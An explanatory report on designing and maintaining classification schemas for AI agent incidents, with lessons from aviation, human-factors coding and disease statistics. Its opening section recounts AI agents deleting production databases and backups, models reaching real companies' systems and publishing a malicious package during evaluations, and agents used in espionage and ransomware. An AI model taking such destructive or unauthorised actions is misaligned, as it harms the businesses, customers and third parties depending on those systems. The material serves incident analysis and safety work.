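# Classification schemas for AI agent incidents, and how to keep them useful over time

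## What an incident record is and why its categories must last

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps, using tools, accounts or other software. While a chatbot returns text, an agent with the right permissions can change a codebase, send email, spend money or delete files. An AI incident is an event in which an AI system causes or contributes to harm, and a near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. Several public bodies and independent projects record such events in fixed fields. A record's schema is the full set of fields and the rules for filling them in, and a taxonomy is the set of categories available within a field.

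### What one record contains

On 24 April 2026 a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a company whose software handles reservations and payments for car-rental firms. The AI Incident Database, a public archive that human editors build from press reports and other open sources, lists the event as *Incident 1469*. The record has a date, a short description and a list of parties by role: Cursor, Anysphere and Anthropic as alleged developers, PocketOS and its founder Jer Crane as deployers, and PocketOS, its customers and car-rental businesses as harmed parties. A separate field names the systems involved, including Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, the coding tool Cursor and the interface of Railway, the hosting service that stored the data. The record also links to three press reports. Software then added labels from a taxonomy of AI risks that MIT researchers maintain.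 These labels give the cause as "AI", the timing as "post-deployment", the intent as "unintentional" and the risk as a lack of capability or robustness.

The record has no field for how much the agent did unsupervised, how far the damage spread or how good the evidence is. The description includes some of this, such as that the agent used a broadly scoped access token and that Railway helped recover data, but someone counting incidents across a thousand records will miss it.

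The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs an automated monitor of AI news, which has its own entry for the same event, *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026). The entry has fields for industry, type of harm and affected groups, and a machine-written explanation that the event counts as an incident because the harm was realized, not just potential. It includes a 30-hour outage and "significant data loss" but not the recovery. It also places PocketOS under real estate, presumably because the software that wrote the entry linked "rental" to property.

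Several kinds of people use these records. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, list preventing repeats, spotting new risks, checking whether safety measures work and estimating risks for insurance policies. An engineer who wants to prevent a repeat of the PocketOS incident needs to know how it happened, including the details of the token and the backups that were lost with the database. A regulator needs to know who was responsible and how serious the harm was. An insurer needs to know how often incidents happen and what they cost, so the counts must stay comparable from year to year. Designers of safety tests need realistic failures to test for, and Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Incident Registry*, built a catalogue of agent events for that purpose. They found that every case in InjecAgent, a public suite of agent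 tests, starts with an attacker. Agents also do damage without one, as when Replit's coding agent deleted a live database in 2025.

### What counts as an incident, and how many times

As of July 2025, there was no consensus definition of an AI incident, according to Wei and Heim. Three of the main public repositories differ mostly in how they treat harm that did not happen.

*Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as "an alleged harm or near harm event" to people, property or the environment in which an AI system is implicated. The harm is "alleged" because the editors record public allegations and do not rule on them. An event counts as near harm only if something outside the system prevented the harm. It is near harm when a robot moves dangerously until a nearby worker cuts the power, but usually not when the robot detects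 its own abnormal movement and shuts down, because the safeguard worked. A paper that demonstrates a weakness nobody has exploited goes into a separate class called "issues".

The OECD paper *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) uses "incident" only for events that lead to injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of rights, or harm to property, communities or the environment. An event that could plausibly lead to one of these, including a near miss, is a "hazard".

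The third repository, AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies), began in June 2019 as a private project and is now, according to the OECD's *AIAAIC Repository*, an independent public-interest resource. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) quotes its definition of an incident as a sudden event that becomes public and "causes or potentially causes harm". Under this definition, a failure that a company keeps quiet is not an incident until it becomes public.

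The AI Incident Database's guide describes a voice-cloning scam in which the victim is about to transfer money when a bank employee steps in. The database counts this as an incident. Under the OECD's definition it is a hazard, and under AIAAIC's it is an incident once the story becomes public. If bank staff became much better at stepping in while the number of scam attempts stayed the same, the OECD's incident count would fall but the AI Incident Database's would not change.

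The choice of definition can greatly change how many records count as incidents. In an early coding of 100 records in the AI Incident Database, harm had occurred in 41, 15 were near misses, and 44 were unclear. Excluding only the near misses would leave 85 records, while requiring confirmed harm would leave 41. The 44 unclear records are more worrying, because they mean the evidence often could not support the distinction between harm and near misses that the definitions depend on.

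Sidhu and colleagues sort the definitions into two groups, but leave open whether anyone should standardise the definitions. Most policy-oriented ones, including the EU AI Act's, are tied to realized harm. For a database, at least, it seems better to include near misses and label them, because readers can filter them out but nobody can recover events that the editors never recorded. However, near misses come to light haphazardly. Sidhu and colleagues point out that AI has no widely adopted near-miss surveillance like that in other high-risk fields.

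A definition determines which events qualify as incidents, but the number of records also depends on whether one record stands for an event, a campaign, a victim or a report. Atherton and McGregor tell editors to attach every later article, lawsuit or regulator's notice to the original incident, but they also let a campaign and one of its constituent events each have a record when both are useful. The result can be uneven. In the AI Incident Database's list of *AI agent systems*, a Chinese state-linked espionage campaign against roughly 30 targets is one record. Three episodes from July 2026, in which Anthropic's models reached real companies' systems during cybersecurity evaluations, each have their own record, and one of those records covers four separate runs.

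The OECD's monitor counts clusters of news articles. According to its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, the software adds articles to an event for only four days, and later articles are likely to become a separate event. A slow-breaking story can therefore count as two events. Kumar and colleagues merge all reports of an event into one record, and give a campaign one record however many victims it had. Their percentages are thus percentages of records, and they warn against reading them any other way.

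### Five fields for agent incidents

The general databases developed around AI systems that mostly classified data, made recommendations or generated content. Agents raise questions that those schemas often leave to free text, and five fields cover most of these questions.

Autonomy level is how much the agent did during the event without a person deciding. According to the AI Incident Database, the operators of the espionage campaign just mentioned reportedly used Anthropic's Claude Code to automate 80 to 90 percent of the intrusions. Kumar and colleagues use four levels: assistant, approval-gated copilot, semi-autonomous and fully autonomous. The field describes the event rather than the product, because a tool that asks for approval at every step gets little supervision if its user clicks "yes" without reading.

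The failure locus is where the failure began, which may be the model, the software around it, its tools and permissions, its inputs, or the people and organisation using it. It can be hard to identify, as the PocketOS incident shows. In the OECD entry, the agent misinterpreted a routine task, which points to the model. The access token in the AI Incident Database record points to permissions, and also to whoever issued the token. A single label of "AI" does not distinguish between these possibilities.

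Adversary presence is whether someone deliberately triggered or exploited the failure. The AI Incident Database's page on *Production database servers* has two records from July 2026 that differ on this. In one, a ransomware operator used an agent to wreck a victim's systems and leave a ransom demand. In the other, twelve days later, the software engineer Bruno Lemos reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had deleted a production database during local testing. Both concern damage around a production database, but better defences against intruders would not have prevented the deletion Lemos reported.

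Blast radius is how far an incident's effects spread, in systems, people, money and time, and whether anyone can undo them. According to the AI Incident Database, during one of the July evaluations Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that stayed public for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. This account includes the time and the number of systems but not the cost, which is often missing.

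Confidence is how well the evidence supports the record or a single field in it. The number of press reports is a poor measure of it. Incident 1469 has three reports, but at least two retell the founder's own complaint. Kumar and colleagues mark a record as medium-confidence when the original source is unavailable and only a secondary report supports it. The Goals, Methods and Failures taxonomy, one of those that the AI Incident Database hosts, marks each label in a record as "known" or "potential".

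### Why categories go out of date

Sidhu and colleagues divide incident taxonomies into those that classify why an event happened and those that classify what harm it did. They see little problem with a database using several at once, because the taxonomies answer different questions. Competing definitions are more of a problem, because legal duties depend on them. But nobody has applied any of the AI Incident Database's taxonomies to the whole collection, and the ones built around technology also become outdated.

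Their example is a taxonomy of AI methods from before the transformer, the 2017 neural-network design that underlies today's language models. It would now put most incidents under "other". A database that set up its technology field in 2016 might have categories for image classifiers, recommender systems and so on. Each year "other" would grow and the field would convey less. Eventually the editors would add "large language model" and "agent". These categories would jump from zero to hundreds of incidents in a single year, and readers couldn't tell how much of the jump was a real increase and how much came from the change in categories. The old "other" records would include an unknown number of incidents involving language models. Finding them would mean rereading every source, and some sources would never have named the system.

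So categories become useless if they are never revised, but revising them breaks the comparison with earlier years. This problem now affects two repositories. Version 2 of the AI Incident Database's guide, dated 1 October 2026, expanded the vocabulary for agent systems and coding assistants. Atherton and McGregor do not require editors who edit an older record to research its missing system tags. That is sensible for a small team, but it means that growth in the yearly count of records tagged "AI agent systems" reflects both more agent incidents and more tagging.

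The OECD says it replaced its earlier machine-learning classifier with language models in November 2024 and is re-annotating older entries with the new method. Once complete, that should make the series consistent again. But the new method relies on particular OpenAI models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and o3-mini), and when the OECD replaces them, the counts may shift again even if the definitions stay the same. Classifying one set of records under both the old and the new scheme would at least measure the shift.

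Some categories stay useful longer than others. "Did a person approve the action?" makes sense for both a trading program from the 1990s and a coding agent in 2026, whereas "transformer-based" does not. Atherton and McGregor take a similar approach. They tell editors to ignore marketing labels such as "agentic" and to tag a system as an agent only on evidence of consequential, multi-step action through tools, permissions or delegated authority. They also have editors pair a specific product name with a broader class. The product name gives engineers detail, and it can go out of date without much harm because trends are tracked by class.

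### Four tests for a field

A schema should keep a field only if people can fill it in from the evidence they have, independent coders agree on the answer, its meaning holds as the technology changes, and the answer changes what somebody does.

Many attractive fields fail for lack of evidence. Kumar and colleagues had fields for the privileges of an agent's tools and for bands of financial loss, but left both out of their analysis because too few records had the information. Both fields are closely tied to failure locus and blast radius. A company with its own logs can fill in fields that an editor working from news stories cannot. Even a company may not know in the first days how many people were affected. The reporting template that Sidhu and colleagues propose lets reporters mark such entries as known, estimated or unknown.

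Agreement between coders needs a correction for luck. Suppose two people independently code 100 records for adversary presence and give the same answer on 80. If each of them marks half the records "yes" and half "no", they would match on about 50 by chance alone: 25 where both happen to mark "yes" and 25 where both mark "no". Cohen's kappa, named after the psychologist Jacob Cohen, is the share of the possible agreement beyond chance that the coders achieved:

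kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.6

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the agreement expected by chance. The correction for chance matters most when one answer dominates. If each coder marks "no" on 90 of 100 records, chance alone gives 82 matches (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82), and the same 80 agreements yield a kappa of about −0.11, slightly worse than guessing. Kappa doesn't measure whether labels are correct, so two coders who read the same mistaken article can agree perfectly. It also requires the coders to work independently. A second reviewer checked every record in Kumar and colleagues' registry but could see the first set of labels, so Kumar and colleagues rightly report no agreement statistic.

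Categories can become less useful over time because "other" grows, but also because coders gradually change how they apply a definition. A codebook may keep the term "fully autonomous" for ten years while coders slowly apply a stricter standard, as behaviour that once seemed remarkable becomes ordinary. The counts then become less comparable across years, even though nobody has revised the codebook. Tying each level to something observable, such as whether a person approved the harmful action, makes it harder for coders' standards to shift.

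The last test of a category is whether anyone can use it. Adversary presence passes easily, since a test designer who learns that many agent failures involve no attacker can write tests without one. The "post-deployment" label on the PocketOS record does worse. It is easy to fill in, coders would probably agree on it, and it will mean the same in 2040, but a product in commercial use has obviously been deployed, so it is hard to think of anyone who would act differently after reading the label. It might still be useful on other records, since one of the evaluation incidents of July 2026 involved an internal research model.

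## Aviation: occurrence categories, human-error codes and a redefined runway incursion

Aviation authorities use shared categories for accidents and incidents, and have had to keep revising them. They record what happened separately from why it happened. What happened, such as a plane running off the runway, is often clear within a day, but investigators can take a year or more to work out why, and may still disagree at the end. Because the two are recorded separately, an event can be counted in the statistics long before the investigation is over.

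Governments report accidents and incidents to the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, through its Accident/Incident Data Reporting system (ADREP). The ADREP taxonomy is a large set of fields, each with a list of permitted values, and ICAO is updating it. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) manages the taxonomy's details because the European reporting software, ECCAIRS, depends on them.

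In ICAO's *ECCAIRS 2 Workshop* (2026), a set of training slides for people who enter these reports, each occurrence has a class for its severity and one or more categories for its type. The coder also lists the events that made up the occurrence. Explanatory factors, such as trouble between a pilot and a piece of equipment, go into separate fields, along with the person or organisation concerned. If nobody yet knows what led to a crash, the coder can put an event marked "unknown" before it. In ECCAIRS 4, an earlier version of the software, events had four levels of detail, and coders could stop at any level, so they didn't have to guess when they had little evidence.

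### The occurrence categories

The occurrence categories come from a joint team of ICAO and the Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST), a group of government officials and industry leaders. CAST/ICAO's *Aviation Occurrence Categories* (2017) lists 36, including "runway excursion", "turbulence encounter" and "bird", while ICAO's 2026 slides give the number as 37. Each category has a short code, a definition and usage notes on what belongs in it and what belongs elsewhere.

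One occurrence can have several categories. If an engine fails and the crew then loses control, the coder enters both the engine failure and the loss of control. But if the failure itself made the aircraft uncontrollable, the coder enters only the failure. The category counts therefore add up to more than the number of occurrences, and the count for "loss of control" excludes aircraft that a failure made uncontrollable. Agent incidents often involve a similar chain of events, such as an agent leaking a password that somebody then uses to delete data. A field that accepts only one label would record either the leak or the deletion, but not both.

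The occurrence categories don't completely separate what happened from why. "Controlled flight into terrain" describes a crash and leaves its cause open, but "fuel related" means that an engine lost power because of a fuel problem. Categories that include a cause work when the cause is physical and investigators can find it quickly, for example by looking in the tank, but motives and misunderstandings are harder to establish.

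The list has two residual categories. "Other" is for occurrences that fit nowhere else, and "unknown or undetermined" is for those with too little information to classify, including missing aircraft and cases awaiting more evidence. If "other" grows, the list probably needs a new category, but a new category wouldn't help if "unknown" grows, because those occurrences lack evidence. ICAO's slides make a similar distinction for the location field, where "not reported" means that nobody supplied a location and "unknown" means that nobody can establish one. AI incident databases would benefit from the same distinction, since a missing autonomy level may mean that a journalist didn't ask or that no log exists.

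### Changing the list without losing the past

The CAST/ICAO team publishes a dated record of revisions that goes back to 2004. Bird strikes were originally under "other". In October 2008 the team gave them their own category and noted that users may wish to replace "other" with "bird" in their older records. Recoding is practical because a report of a bird strike nearly always mentions the bird, but it is optional. Without it, a country's data show a jump in bird strikes in 2008 instead of a continuous series, because earlier strikes are still coded as "other".

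The "medical" category followed in October 2013. Until then, coders had put most passengers' medical emergencies under "cabin safety events", which also covers injuries and problems with carry-on bags. The usage notes for both categories give the date and the old rule, so they serve as a small crosswalk. Someone who wants a series that spans the change can add the new medical cases back into the cabin total, but would have to reread the old cabin records to extract the medical cases. Merging categories is generally easier than splitting them, which is a reason to start with categories somewhat finer than the published statistics need, as long as coders can tell them apart.

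The team handled drones differently, by amending the usage notes of existing categories. In October 2011 it added lost data links to the notes on component failure and loss of control. In April 2013 it extended the definition of an occurrence to unmanned aircraft. In December 2017 it classified an exhausted battery as a fuel problem, in the same category as an airliner running out of kerosene. There is still no "drone" category, and the kind of aircraft is recorded in another field.

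This seems a good model for AI agents. "Unauthorised deletion of data" could cover a badly written script, a coding agent and whatever replaces coding agents, with the type of system recorded separately. The risk is that the mix of systems in a category can change while its name stays the same. If drones multiply, fuel incidents will rise even if no airliner runs out of fuel, and only readers who filter by type of aircraft will see why.

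ATSB's *Occurrence category taxonomy and terminology* requires a new category to be either common in the reports Australia's investigators receive or rare but important. The investigators also hold that a fairly simple scheme greatly improves data quality. According to ICAO's *Updates on Annex 13 and DOC 9756 Amendments*, an expert group that includes regulators, investigators and manufacturers reviews how governments have classified occurrences involving aeroplanes over 5,700 kilograms.

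The occurrence categories spread slowly. CAST/ICAO say they don't expect governments or companies to change existing systems immediately, and describe the list as a target for new systems. Two countries may therefore use the same word with different meanings for years.

### Why it happened: the HFACS codes

The Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS) is a scheme for coding the human side of why an accident happened. Douglas Wiegmann and Scott Shappell developed it from the psychologist James Reason's model of accidents in organisations. It has four levels:

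- Unsafe acts are errors and violations by the people doing the work, such as a pilot who misjudges a landing.
- Preconditions are circumstances that made those acts more likely, such as fatigue, bad weather or poor communication.
- Unsafe supervision covers managers who plan an operation badly, break rules or leave a known problem uncorrected.
- Organisational influences cover the resources, culture and procedures of the company or service.

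The four levels contain 19 categories. Suppose a tired pilot skips a checklist item on a flight that the scheduler should have given to someone else, at an airline with too few pilots. All four levels apply, and at each one a different person could prevent a repeat. An agent's failure locus is layered in a similar way, which is why one framework for agent incidents borrows from human-factors methods.

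The codes are useful only if different people choose the same ones. In *Assessment of the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS)*, Ergai (2013) asked 125 people to code 95 causal factors taken from real accident and incident reports. The coders were safety professionals who had attended two-day HFACS workshops, according to the later journal version by Ergai, Cohen and colleagues, which has the same title. On the four HFACS levels, pairs of coders agreed about 85 percent of the time, with a Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for more than two coders) of 0.79. On the 19 categories, agreement fell to 69 percent and kappa to 0.67. A second session with 59 coders gave almost the same results.

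The averages hide large differences. Kappa was 0.82 for "physical environment" and "failed to correct a known problem", but 0.46 for "decision error". Coders often split between decision errors (roughly, choosing the wrong action) and skill-based errors (carrying out the right action badly). For one factor, 66 percent chose decision error and 31 percent chose skill-based error. For another, only 22 percent of coders chose the most popular of the 19 categories. Merging the two kinds of error would remove much of the disagreement, but they need different remedies, since better judgement won't prevent mistakes in carrying out an action.

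These results are probably near the upper end of what to expect. Ergai's coders were well trained and were given the causal factors, so they didn't have to identify them. The study also used five factors for each category, whereas real accidents produce a much less even mix. Independent results would be useful because Shappell was one of Ergai's advisers, though that isn't grounds for dismissing these numbers.

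O'Connor (2008), in *A Preliminary Evaluation of the Effectiveness of the U.S. Department of Defense*, gave coders a harder task, using the US military's version of HFACS, which adds 147 fine-grained "nanocodes" beneath its categories. After two hours of training on the scheme, 123 naval aviators on a safety course each read one of two accident scenarios, worked out the causes and coded them. Agreement was good on the codes that didn't apply. At least half the aviators chose the same seven codes in the first scenario and the same ten in the second, but none of those 17 reached O'Connor's threshold for substantial agreement.

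That threshold was demanding, because O'Connor's measure compares the spread of answers with a random spread, and on a yes-or-no code about 89 percent of coders must give the same answer to reach 0.6. But agreement with two expert raters was also poor. The experts picked 21 codes for the first scenario and 26 for the second, and the aviators matched them significantly more often than chance on only six and nine of these, respectively. O'Connor blames overlapping codes. For example, the definition of "complacency" mentions overconfidence, which is also a separate code. O'Connor thought the military could cut the number of codes by at least a third.

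A long list of codes also makes overall agreement look better than it is. If the weather was fine, every coder can reject all the weather codes, and those easy rejections count as agreement. This effect was central to a dispute about HFACS. *Evaluating the Reliability of the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System* (Cohen, Wiegmann and Shappell, 2015) reviewed 14 papers and found that most reported acceptable reliability. Burnham (2017), of the US Air Force Safety Center, objected in a letter that three of the studies listed as reliable had found poor agreement on the actual causes, and that their overall scores were good because coders agreed in rejecting codes that obviously didn't apply. By then the Air Force had stopped using the military version for its less serious ground accidents because it was unreliable. Shappell replied that nanocodes are not HFACS, and that the Air Force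 should have trimmed them instead of dropping the framework.

Shappell is right that unreliable coding with 147 nanocodes doesn't show that coding at the four levels is unreliable. But the problems aren't limited to the nanocodes. Ergai found five weak categories among the original 19, and *Coding ATC incident data using HFACS* (2011) reported low consensus when air traffic controllers and human-factors specialists used the scheme in a small military organisation. The evidence is strongest for the four levels, so an AI incident database with a failure-locus field should probably start with a few broad values and add finer ones only after independent coders have shown they can agree on them.

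### The redefined runway incursion

A runway incursion occurs, roughly, when something is on a runway and shouldn't be. Before ICAO produced a standard definition, countries used at least 20 different ones, according to AIN's *New runway incursion rules* (2007). Under the US Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) definition, an event had to create a collision hazard or bring something too close to an aircraft that was taking off, landing or about to do either (*Runway Safety Report*, FAA, 2008). If a lone truck drove onto an empty runway by mistake, the FAA recorded a "surface incident" instead.

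On 1 October 2007, the first day of fiscal year 2008, the FAA adopted ICAO's definition of a runway incursion. The definition covers any incorrect presence of an aircraft, vehicle or person on the protected area of a runway, even if nothing else is nearby, so a truck wrongly on an empty runway now counted. The number of reported incursions was expected to triple, according to testimony published by the US Department of Transportation.

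Gerald Dillingham of the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported the new year's figures under both definitions. Dillingham (2008), in *Aviation Safety*, gives 275 incursions for the first three quarters of fiscal year 2007 under the old definition. For the same months of 2008 there were 712 under the new definition, a rise of 437, or 159 percent. Under the old definition, though, the 2008 figure would have been 293. So the change divides as follows:

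increase under an unchanged definition = 293 − 275 = 18

increase from the new definition = 712 − 293 = 419

The change in definition accounted for about 96 percent of the apparent rise in runway incursions. The remaining growth of 7 percent was still bad news, particularly because traffic had fallen, and it could be seen only by counting incursions under both definitions.

FAA's *Annual Runway Safety Report 2009* estimated what earlier years' figures would have been under the new definition of a runway incursion.

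| Fiscal year | Old US definition | ICAO definition |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 327 | 779 (estimate) |
| 2006 | 330 | 816 (estimate) |
| 2007 | 370 | 892 (estimate) |
| 2008, first three quarters | 293 | 712 |
| 2008, full year | not available | 1,009 |

On these figures, total incursions rose by 13 percent in 2008. A reader comparing the published totals of 370 and 1,009 would have seen a rise of 639, of which 522, or 82 percent, came from the change in definition. This share differs from Dillingham's 96 percent partly because the periods differ and partly because the broader definition makes real growth look larger. There is no single correct split, so an agency that changes a definition should publish counts under both definitions so that readers can make their own calculations.

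The FAA could recount incursions under the new definition because it had always kept records of surface incidents, even those that didn't qualify as incursions under the old one. Without those records, the old and new series could not have been compared. AI incident databases that keep near misses can also recount when their definitions change.

In each of the three quarters, the new count was between 2.3 and 2.5 times the old one. That ratio would give a rough conversion for national totals, but probably not for a single airport, where a confusing taxiway might lead many aircraft onto a runway that no other aircraft is using. It is easy to publish a series that mixes the two definitions, whether by accident or for convenience. Dillingham's ranking of the airports with the most incursions adds seven years of counts under the old definition to most of a year under the new one. A note discloses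 this, but the ranking still gives extra weight to incursions in 2008.

The most serious incursions, in which aircraft narrowly avoided a collision or faced a significant risk of one, met both definitions, so the new definition did not break the series. Their number fell from 53 in 2001 to 24 in 2007 and was 25 in 2008. The FAA had based its safety target on the rate of these events, which turned out to work well for comparisons over time. However, an official of the controllers' union warned that attention to serious incursions shouldn't distract from minor ones.

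The lower severity grades are harder to compare over time, because the FAA kept the letters but changed their meanings. Category D used to mean little or no chance of a collision. It now covers incidents with no immediate safety consequences, such as a lone truck on a runway, while C covers incidents with ample time or distance to avoid a collision. Some events that used to be D apparently became C, and the Department of Transportation's testimony attributes a jump in category C from October 2007 to the redefinition. A chart of category D across that date would mix incidents classified under two definitions, which the FAA could have prevented by using new letters.

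### Near misses and voluntary reports

On 11 July 2007, an Airbus A320 at Fort Lauderdale missed a turn and entered a runway without clearance, just as a Boeing 757 was about to touch down. The 757's crew received an order to abort the landing, and the plane passed about 50 feet above the A320. Nobody was hurt, so a schema that records only actual harm would give this event the same score as the truck on the empty runway.

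The European Risk Classification Scheme, which EU authorities use to grade reported occurrences, is meant for such cases. An analyst first judges what kind of accident the event could have become and how many people could have died. The analyst then records which barriers against that accident worked, failed or remained. These barriers include procedures, crew awareness, warning systems and last-moment recovery. The two judgements place the event on a risk matrix. At Fort Lauderdale, the potential accident was a collision between two airliners, and the A320 had already passed most of the barriers. For the lone truck, the potential harm was much smaller and more barriers remained.

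This information also helps with prevention, because it identifies the safeguard that averted harm. Suppose AI agents at two companies each try to delete a production database. A permission check stops one, and the other fails only because its access token happens to have expired. Neither causes harm, but the second company was lucky and needs to fix something. Recording this information requires more judgement, since coders must agree on what could have happened as well as on what did.

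Near misses reach investigators only if somebody reports them. Pilots, controllers and others in US aviation voluntarily send confidential reports to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). NASA warns that these reports are not a random sample, and that the number on a given subject can't show how common the problem is. People report some kinds of event more readily than others, and their willingness can change from year to year. A count of distinct reported events is at best a minimum for the true number, and turning it into a rate would also require a measure of exposure.

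When several people report the same event, such as both pilots and the controller, ASRS analysts can combine their reports into one record. ICAO's slides likewise require official reports of the same occurrence to share a file number. Network of Analysts' *ECG Chapter 2* (2022), a European coding guide, also gives each occurrence a single number and puts each reporter's own identifier in a separate field. With both numbers, an analyst can count events and still see how many people reported each one.

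## Medicine: causes of death coded twice, and patient-safety reports made shorter

The FAA could recount runway incursions because it happened to have the right records, but health statisticians plan for a recount whenever their categories change. They use the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), which the World Health Organization (WHO) maintains so that countries can compare causes of death and illness. A new revision has appeared roughly every ten years since 1900 to keep up with medicine. The United States used the ninth revision, ICD-9, for deaths from 1979 to 1998 and switched to ICD-10 in 1999.

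ICD-10 increased the number of categories from about 5,000 to about 8,000, but it disrupted death statistics more by changing the rules for choosing among the conditions on a death certificate. A doctor lists these conditions as a chain, with the one that led directly to death on the top line and the one that started the chain on the lowest. Other contributing conditions go in a separate part. Official statistics count one underlying cause per death, normally the one on the lowest line of the chain. But doctors sometimes write the chain backwards, or enter something uninformative such as "cardiac arrest", so the ICD includes rules for picking a better cause. When those rules change, the same certificate can count towards a different disease.

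### Coding the same deaths twice

Anderson, Miniño and colleagues (2001) measured the effect in *Comparability of Cause of Death Between ICD–9 and ICD–10* by taking deaths from 1996 that already had ICD-9 codes and coding them again under ICD-10. Their sample had 1,852,671 deaths, or 80 percent of the year's total. Software did nearly all the recoding. It rejected more than 450,000 records, and staff had time to code only 13,703 of those by hand, so there are no comparability ratios for some causes that usually need a human coder, such as maternal deaths.

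For each of the other causes, they calculated a comparability ratio:

comparability ratio = deaths assigned to the cause under ICD-10 / deaths assigned to it under ICD-9

For septicaemia (blood poisoning), the ratio is 21,258 / 17,791 = 1.1949. Both counts come from the same set of deaths, so the new revision alone raised the figure by nearly 20 percent.

| Cause of death | Comparability ratio | Main reason |
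|---|---|---|
| Influenza and pneumonia | 0.6982 | Pneumonia now counts as a consequence of many more conditions |
| Viral hepatitis | 0.8343 | It now counts as a consequence of HIV |
| Cancer | 1.0068 | Gains and losses nearly cancel out |
| Septicaemia | 1.1949 | It now takes precedence over pneumonia and includes septic shock |
| Alzheimer's disease | 1.5536 | A definitive diagnosis is no longer necessary |

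A ratio can be near 1 even when many deaths move into and out of a category. Under ICD-10, many deaths that used to be counted as pneumonia were counted as cancer, while some that used to be counted as cancer were counted as HIV.

The ratio for influenza and pneumonia deaths is enough to correct a short trend by hand. The United States recorded 91,871 of these deaths in 1998, under ICD-9, and 63,686 in 1999, under ICD-10.

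apparent fall = 91,871 − 63,686 = 28,185, or 30.7 percent

1998 deaths on the ICD-10 basis = 91,871 × 0.6982 = 64,144

corrected fall = 64,144 − 63,686 = 458, or 0.7 percent

Anyone comparing the two published totals might have credited a vaccine or a mild winter with saving 28,000 lives.

The correction is less reliable when the mix of deaths within a category is changing. Under ICD-9, a death certificate that mentioned "Alzheimer's-type dementia" was coded as presenile dementia, and ICD-10 moved nearly all such deaths to Alzheimer's disease. Between 1996 and 1998, deaths coded as Alzheimer's disease rose from 21,397 to 22,725, while deaths coded as presenile dementia rose from 11,877 to 15,672. Adding the two gives a rough ICD-10 figure of 38,397 for 1998, and a ratio of about 1.69. Multiplying the 1998 Alzheimer's count by the 1996 ratio gives 35,306, which is 3,091 fewer deaths, and that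 difference would look like a real increase in 1999. Anderson and colleagues thought the ratio for 1999 could be as high as 1.8 or 1.9.

This problem will probably be worse for AI agents, because the mix of systems in use changes much faster than the mix of diseases. An incident database that revises its categories should therefore double-code records from the year of the switch rather than from a few years earlier. It will also have far fewer records than national death statistics do. In a category of 20 incidents, three extra ones move the ratio from 1 to 1.15. CDC's *Health, United States* warns that even ratios based on national death counts may not suit figures for a particular age group, race or sex.

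Double coding can also reveal mistakes. Under ICD-10's rules, a death counted as a motor vehicle accident only if the certificate made clear that the vehicle had a motor, which gave a ratio of 0.8527. US officials decided that a crash on a highway or road was sufficient evidence, and the ratio rose to 0.9754. Errors in the coding software caused part of the drop in deaths from viral hepatitis and tuberculosis. Without double coding, any of these drops could have been mistaken for progress in public health. The software removes disagreement between coders by applying the same rules to every certificate, but an error in a rule then affects every certificate the rule covers. A database that recodes its archive with a language model runs a similar risk and could also use double coding to check for errors.

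### Keeping old terms and changing the lists

ICD-10 used a single list both to describe diseases and to count them. WHO separated these jobs in ICD-11, which it planned for countries to use from 2022. The descriptions are in the Foundation, a large store of diseases, injuries, symptoms, external causes and other concepts. A concept can belong to several branches, so tuberculous meningitis is both an infection and a brain disease. This makes medical sense, but adding up the branches would count some deaths twice. For statistics, WHO therefore draws separate lists from the Foundation, each for a particular purpose. Within each list, every concept has one parent and the categories don't overlap.

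According to Oxford IHTM's *The ICD-11 Foundation and Linearization*, a concept keeps the same identifier in every list. *ICD-11*, by Harrison, Weber and colleagues, links the new structure to the arrival of networked computing. The main statistical list has to stay fairly short to be practical, but Harrison and colleagues explain that its index still includes the concepts left out of the list. A coder can therefore look up a rare condition that has no category of its own.

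An AI incident database could work in a similar way. Editors might record "deletion of a production database through an overly broad access token" as a concept with a permanent identifier. One list would count it under permissions and another under loss of data. If next year's report needed different groups, the editors could change a list without changing the records. But they could not group incidents by type of token if nobody had recorded it. This approach also would not have prevented the break in pneumonia deaths, which came from a change in the rules for picking one cause out of several.

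Terms also go out of use. Regulators and drug companies code side effects and other clinical information with MedDRA, the Medical Dictionary for Regulatory Activities. It has more than 81,000 terms at its most detailed level and is updated twice a year, according to Sharma's *Introduction to MedDRA* (2021). MedDRA's maintainers flag vague, outdated or misspelled terms as "non-current" and advise against further use, but keep them in the dictionary so that analysts can still retrieve old records, according to Oracle's *Use the MedDRA Browser*.

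Under this approach, the FAA would have kept its old runway-incursion category D but closed it to new entries, instead of reusing the letter. This takes almost no effort, so an AI incident database seems to have little reason to delete a category or reuse its name. With two updates a year, each record should also include the schema version that the coder used.

### WHO's shorter incident report

A patient-safety report is closer to an AI incident record than a death certificate is. It describes an event, such as a wrong dose or a fall, and its writer often doesn't know yet why it happened. WHO's first attempt at a common scheme for these reports was a framework with ten classes, which an international panel produced after long consultation. The classes included the type of incident, the outcomes for the patient and the organisation, the contributing factors, how someone detected the problem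 and what people did to limit the harm. WHO's *The conceptual framework for the international classification for patient safety* (2009) states that the framework "is not a classification". It organises the subject but doesn't give coders a finished set of categories.

Many people found the framework a good starting point for designing a reporting system, but few systems adopted it. According to WHO's *Patient safety incident reporting and learning systems*, this was because many countries already had a system, the framework covered much more than incident reports, and not many people had heard of it.

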